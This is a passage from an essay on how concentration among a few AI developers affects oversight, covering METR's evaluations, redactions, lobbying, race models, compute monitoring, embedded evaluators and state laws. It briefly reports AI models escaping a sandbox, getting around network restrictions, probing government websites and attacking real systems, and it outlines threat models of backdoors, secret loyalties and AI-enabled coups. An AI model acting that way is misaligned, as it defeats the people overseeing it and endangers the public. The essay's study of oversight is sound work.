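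A company can also give the public a true statement that omits important information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2, so readers couldn't tell whether the factor was 1.2 or almost 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

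In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned about this disagreement because METR was free to point it out.

Companies' control over what METR publishes has varied:

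| Assessment | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | The companies approved which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say when this affected its findings |

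For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and a questionnaire. It had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes the arrangement with the four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR has criticized a company in public even though the company controlled the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR replied that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion and had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later. It has also seen the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and reviewed the company's reasons for the redactions.

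Still, when there are only a few developers, an evaluator depends more on each one for access. An evaluator that could study 30 similar companies would lose little if one ended its access, but an evaluator with only three would lose a third of the companies it could study. METR's criticism suggests that this dependence hasn't made it timid, though a less established evaluator might be more cautious.

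Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but couldn't properly check whether its safeguards worked in the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that they did. The article adds that OpenAI had no obligation to follow the institute's advice.

### Who shapes the rules?

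Governments need expert advice to regulate AI, and many of the experts work for the companies the rules would restrict. Each company also has more reason to lobby when there are few companies in the industry. If a proposed law would cost an industry $900 million, each of three equal companies would save $300 million by defeating it, so any of them might pay for a $50 million campaign by itself. With 100 equal companies, each would save only $9 million and would prefer to let the others pay.

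In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and it would have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

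Companies can write useful proposals, including some that would restrict the companies themselves. White mentions an essay in which Amodei proposes a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Such a limit could make everyone safer, but it might also protect whichever company was ahead when it took effect. To weigh the safety benefit against the advantage to that company, lawmakers would need the kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

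Money can influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favor lighter AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Competing companies can therefore limit one another's influence, but they are less likely to do so on a rule they all dislike, such as a duty to disclose how they train their models.

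People also move between government and the companies. In September 2026 the chair of another House of Commons committee objected to Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to a global lobbying role. Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair calls this a clear conflict of interest and asks how the government would protect commercially valuable information that Clifford might see at the agency. She doesn't accuse him of misusing his position. But if only a few companies understand the most advanced AI, governments will struggle to find advisers who have no ties to any of them.

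It is hard to know how much any of this affects the law. Companies in industries with hundreds of competitors also lobby, often successfully, and politicians may have their own reasons to oppose strict rules. The draft bill is evidence of what Anthropic wanted in October, and the reaction to it shows that critics can push back once they see the text.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

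The most extreme way to escape oversight would be to overthrow the people responsible for it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group do this:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people then used, including in the armed forces.
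- A few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) describe a similar danger they call a "snap coup". Whoever controlled a superintelligent system could subvert any political or military authority, and an engineer might gain that control by hiding a backdoor in the system. Even without a coup, a group with such a system might be too powerful for elections or courts to restrain.

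These dangers would make secrecy about internal models more serious. A secret loyalty would be hard to find even with full access to a model, and if only the developer's own staff could look for it, they might include the person who put it there.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil revenue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but they focus more on the incentives of those who control the AI. Companies and governments that got their income from AI would have less reason to invest in people's education and health or to keep their goodwill.

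A company or country would need a large lead to dominate the rest. Some of the people whose views Amadori and colleagues survey expect AI that automates AI research to create such a lead, because a small advantage would keep growing. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of the next, then starts progressing twice as fast while the other's pace stays the same. A year later, the leader is 16 months ahead. If both had doubled their pace, the gap would have shrunk to two months, because the second developer would do four months' worth of work in two.

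So far there is little sign that one company is pulling ahead of the rest. The leader on public rankings keeps changing, though the rankings don't cover internal models. AI companies also still depend on chip suppliers, electricity and the protection of the courts, none of which they can easily replace. In Mohseni's model, whoever controls an input that others can't replace has leverage over them.

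A takeover by a small group would also require AI that obeyed it. People who expect superintelligence to escape all human control think no group would stay in charge for long, and others doubt that AI will ever give anyone a decisive military advantage. An AI-enabled coup is therefore speculative, but making AI more obedient could increase the risk of one, so developers who get better at this also have to worry more about whom the AI obeys.

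### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers run with colleagues elsewhere, measures secrecy more systematically. It scores companies on 100 questions about how they build their main AI models, how the models work and how people use them. A company that met every standard would score 100.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in the first edition, in 2023, the best of ten companies scored between 47 and 54 and the worst scored 12. The average rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) sorts the 13 companies in the 2025 edition into groups that scored around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM scoring highest.

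The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. In 2025, the researchers made several of the standards stricter and added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. If those four had averaged 15, like the lowest group, the other nine would have averaged about 51, and adding the four would account for more than half of the fall. It wouldn't account for the drop in Meta's score from 60 to 31, though the stricter standards may have contributed to that.

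The index also measures disclosure rather than safety. A company could score high by publishing every detail of a dangerous model, yet get no credit for sensitive evidence it shared only with a good evaluator. Even so, when a company discloses nothing about its training data or computing, outsiders have a harder time checking its other claims.

### Why do companies keep so much secret?

Having few developers doesn't by itself explain why companies disclose so little. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* argues that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. The range of transparency scores supports this, since companies in the same industry scored from about 15 to above 75. But these companies may not all face the same incentives. IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so it probably has less to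 lose by explaining how its models work.

Competition better explains the redactions in METR's report, because Anthropic gave it as the reason. It can also weaken the limits that companies put on their products. After a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, the US Defense Department reduced its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced within hours a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company that expects a competitor to take its place has less reason to refuse a customer or to reveal a problem that might delay a product.

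Security is sometimes a good reason for secrecy too. Anthropic also says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and OpenAI has limited its cybersecurity model to vetted users. Instructions for a cyberattack would be no safer to publish if there were more developers. Governments can also impose secrecy. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #172* that the US government told its own AI evaluator, CAISI, to stop publishing evaluations.

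Byrne's request for a confidential copy helps to separate these explanations. Concern about competitors or criminals justifies not publishing the evidence, but sharing it with a committee that could keep it secret would pose little risk of helping either group. If Anthropic still refused, it would have to argue that the committee couldn't protect the information, or give some other reason for withholding it.

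Concentration matters most once a company decides to keep something secret. If dozens of companies had models as capable as Anthropic's, researchers could learn much about such models from whichever company was most open. With only a few such companies, one company's redactions can hide much of what researchers could learn. A single developer would have no competitors to protect its methods from, but nobody outside it could build a comparable model to check its claims.

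## How concentration among few developers can help oversight

A company that fears its competitors has reason to hide its methods and to hurry. With fewer competitors, it might spend longer on safety, and governments and evaluators would have fewer companies to watch.

### Why more competitors can mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

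How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing, which is called its enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the maximum capability and the enmity are both 1, and two teams each choose a safety of 0.5 without knowing their own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by 1 percentage point. A win is worth 0.5 to it on average, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 1 percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its safety, so both stay at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

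With five teams, the same cut still raises a team's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. But each team would have won only a fifth of the time without the cut, so the added danger lowers its expected payoff by just 0.002. All five keep cutting until their safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster reaches 80 percent. In general, when teams know nothing about capability, each chooses a safety of µ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, where µ is the maximum capability, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams.

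The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| Enmity | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| 0.5 | Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

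Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, and lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Teams that know about capability are more dangerous than teams that know nothing about it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to rush. But when enmity is 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

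More teams can also make the race safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners, as it does when the maximum capability is 5. If enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Here only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

The percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured enmity or the maximum capability. The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that cutting safety always makes a team faster, and that no customers or regulators punish teams for doing so. It supports the claim that competition weakens the motive for caution, but it can't show how well anyone would oversee two companies or five.

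Newer research mostly agrees that competition can make AI development less safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them toward speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The results suggest that people chose unsafe development partly because of what their opponent did and because they feared falling behind, not only because they liked risk. Volunteers in a game have far less at stake than a company does, but even a race between two players can be unsafe.

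There is less agreement about whether rivals should know about each other's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out agreements between teams. Such agreements could make knowledge of rivals' progress more useful, because companies that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are doing so. An inspector could tell them without revealing how anyone's models work.

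Reducing the number of companies in one country might not end the race, because a single American developer could still hurry because of a Chinese one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is mainly about a race between the United States and China. It argues that such a race would promote secrecy, leave less time for alignment work and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

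### Why chips are easier to watch than code

Governments can keep track of a few large computing projects more easily than thousands of small ones. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects. Officials can count them, sellers can refuse to supply them, and large data centers are hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments have few places to check.

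California's law on frontier developers covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching that threshold in three months takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the data center needs about 45 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, and so would the chips' manufacturer.

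Monitoring is less useful for finding developers who are a few years behind. If better methods reduced the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 32,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in three years. Developers can also save computing by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or by improving a model after its main training. Political support for monitoring has also varied. A 2023 US order required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. However, California has put the same threshold into law, and the largest data centers have become bigger and easier to spot.

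Open-weight models create a different problem, because nobody can recall them. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because it controlled the weights. In one of the imagined scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. Uncensored copies spread, criminals use them for automated hacking, and governments can't get the weights back. But in another scenario, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them, and CFG credits open-weight models with preventing that kind of concentration.

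### Inspectors inside the companies

When there are only a few frontier developers, one evaluator can study most of them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's later study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Studying four companies that way would take about ten people, which is realistic for a nonprofit, but studying 40 would take about 100, and few people have the necessary expertise.

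Evaluators also need to see unfinished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To catch problems during internal deployment, evaluators also have to know how the company monitors its models and responds when something looks wrong.

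In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they had access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides which material falls into those categories.

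The next month OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations:

| Organization | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error | The first phase covers only that run |
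| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these arrangements as a pilot. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and critics say the pilot falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat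 Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot doesn't keep Altman's promise.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access Transluce's staff get isn't comparable to an employee's. They have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company could learn of a problem with an unreleased model even if the public never did.

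Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Both pilots will continue into 2027, so it is too early to judge their findings, though METR's work at Anthropic has already produced an outside estimate of the company's acceleration and a public disagreement over its warning threshold.

### What bank examiners can do that AI evaluators can't

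Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their location but not their powers:

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they have access | The law requires it | Anthropic agreed to it |
| What they can publish | Very little, because most findings are confidential | Their conclusions, subject to redactions |
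| What happens if the company ignores them | Their agency can impose fines or order changes | They can criticize the company in public |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many people in that position. METR has still criticized Anthropic publicly, but it cannot stop a training run.

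Legal powers aren't enough either. Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had examiners based at the bank, with the access and authority that METR lacks. In a 2017 review of its own work, the agency found that the examiners had known by early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about abuse of the bank's sales incentives but hadn't followed them up properly. The abuse continued for years, and the agency didn't fine the bank over it until 2016.

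Concentration can also make developers harder to punish. A regulator can close a small bank and let its customers move elsewhere, but closing one of the largest could damage the whole economy. Similarly, a government might hesitate to shut down an AI model that thousands of hospitals and power companies use. The decision would be easier if those users could switch to another company's model the same day.

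### What the law requires

Three American states have begun to replace voluntary promises with legal duties:

| Law | Main duties for large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
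| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The California and New York laws impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Concentration makes this approach practical, because a state can cover most frontier development in the country by regulating a few companies that can afford to comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A company can't end a legally required audit at will, as it can end METR's access.

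The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and much less for the leaders. If a company expected to earn $50 million by releasing a model a week sooner, the fine alone would not be enough reason to report a problem, though the company might still do so to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits.

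### Can one developer stop by itself?

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in the summer and fall of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios described the pause as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning.

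The second pause followed an incident on September 20. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that an agent that was supposed to search for information got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate its agents had come only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI said it would start a new training run instead of resuming the one involved. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

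On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. A few hours later, it announced that it was pausing training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A few days later, it delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

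These decisions show that a leading developer can stop while its competitors continue, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would make seem unlikely. But they required less sacrifice than a long halt would. The second pause ended on October 1, six days after OpenAI announced it, while Mozilla puts the gap between closed and open models at more than four months. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. Pausing some training may have made that shortage easier to manage.

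OpenAI's competitors promised to slow down but didn't stop in the same way. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that there was no formal agreement to pause in August. On September 12, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused nonessential training, froze some reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. But Anthropic did this in response to its own models' attacks on real systems. None of these reports describes a matching halt at Google or Meta.

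A small number of companies makes an agreement easier to reach. Four companies form six pairs that have to trust one another, while 40 companies form 780. But distrust can still prevent an agreement among only four. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, identifies distrust as the main barrier, because few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Embedded evaluators could help by checking whether each company had kept its promise. Governments could also require a pause, but President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead.

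### Who had leverage in the Pentagon dispute?

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 tested whether a leading developer could limit how a government uses its AI. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department penalized the company, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply its own models.

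A made-up example shows why a second supplier mattered. Suppose Claude is worth 100 units to the department without restrictions and 80 with them. Another company's model is worth 95, but the work of switching reduces that to 85, so the department won't accept Anthropic's restrictions. If no other company had a comparable model, or if every company insisted on the same restrictions, the department would do better to accept them.

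Anthropic therefore had enough leverage to refuse but not to decide how the military used AI. Altman said OpenAI's agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If the two companies' limits were really similar, the department may have objected less to the limits than to letting Anthropic enforce them.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that AI companies have become too powerful for governments to control. The department could punish one leading developer and replace it the same day because the industry had several. However, it used that power to escape a company's limits, not to make the company safer. A single dominant developer would have been harder to pressure, which would have protected people from government misuse in this case but left them less protected from the developer.

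### Telling the causes apart

Concentration seems to help people who have a legal right to inspect AI companies, because an auditor can cover four companies more thoroughly than 40. It seems to hurt researchers who depend on the companies' goodwill, since with only four companies they have fewer chances of finding one willing to share what it knows. The case for concentration is therefore much stronger where the law gives inspectors access and lets them report what they find. In 2026, most of the deepest access was still voluntary.

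The events of 2026 suggest that the number of developers isn't the main influence on oversight, though no controlled comparison can test this. The same few companies led the field in January and November, yet evaluators had much better access by November, after public alarm over the Hugging Face attack and promises by the companies' leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave evaluators different levels of access while facing much the same competition.

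Future changes could help separate the effect of numbers from the effects of secrecy, racing and legal powers:

| Possible cause | A change to watch | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | A new company enters well behind the leaders, or a weak one leaves | Evaluators' access or the depth of their work changes, although the race at the front doesn't |
| Racing | A rival catches up with the leader | The leader spends less time testing models, although the number of companies stays the same |
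| Secrecy | New York's disclosure rules take effect in 2027 | Outsiders find problems sooner, although the race is as close as before |
| Legal powers | Audits begin in Illinois in 2028 | Auditors get information that the same company had refused to voluntary evaluators |

Comparing the effects of a distant newcomer with those of a close rival would be especially useful, because people often treat the number of companies and the intensity of the race as the same thing. Merging the weaker companies would do little for safety if testing time fell only when a rival caught up. But if evaluators became overstretched whenever a company entered, limiting the number of companies would help them, as would training more evaluators.

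With so few companies, one new product or frightening incident could change all of their behavior at once and hide the effect of a law. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking companies to record certain figures now, such as how many days they test each model before using it internally and how many of evaluators' requests they refuse. Regulators could also compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, who face similar competition but fewer legal duties.
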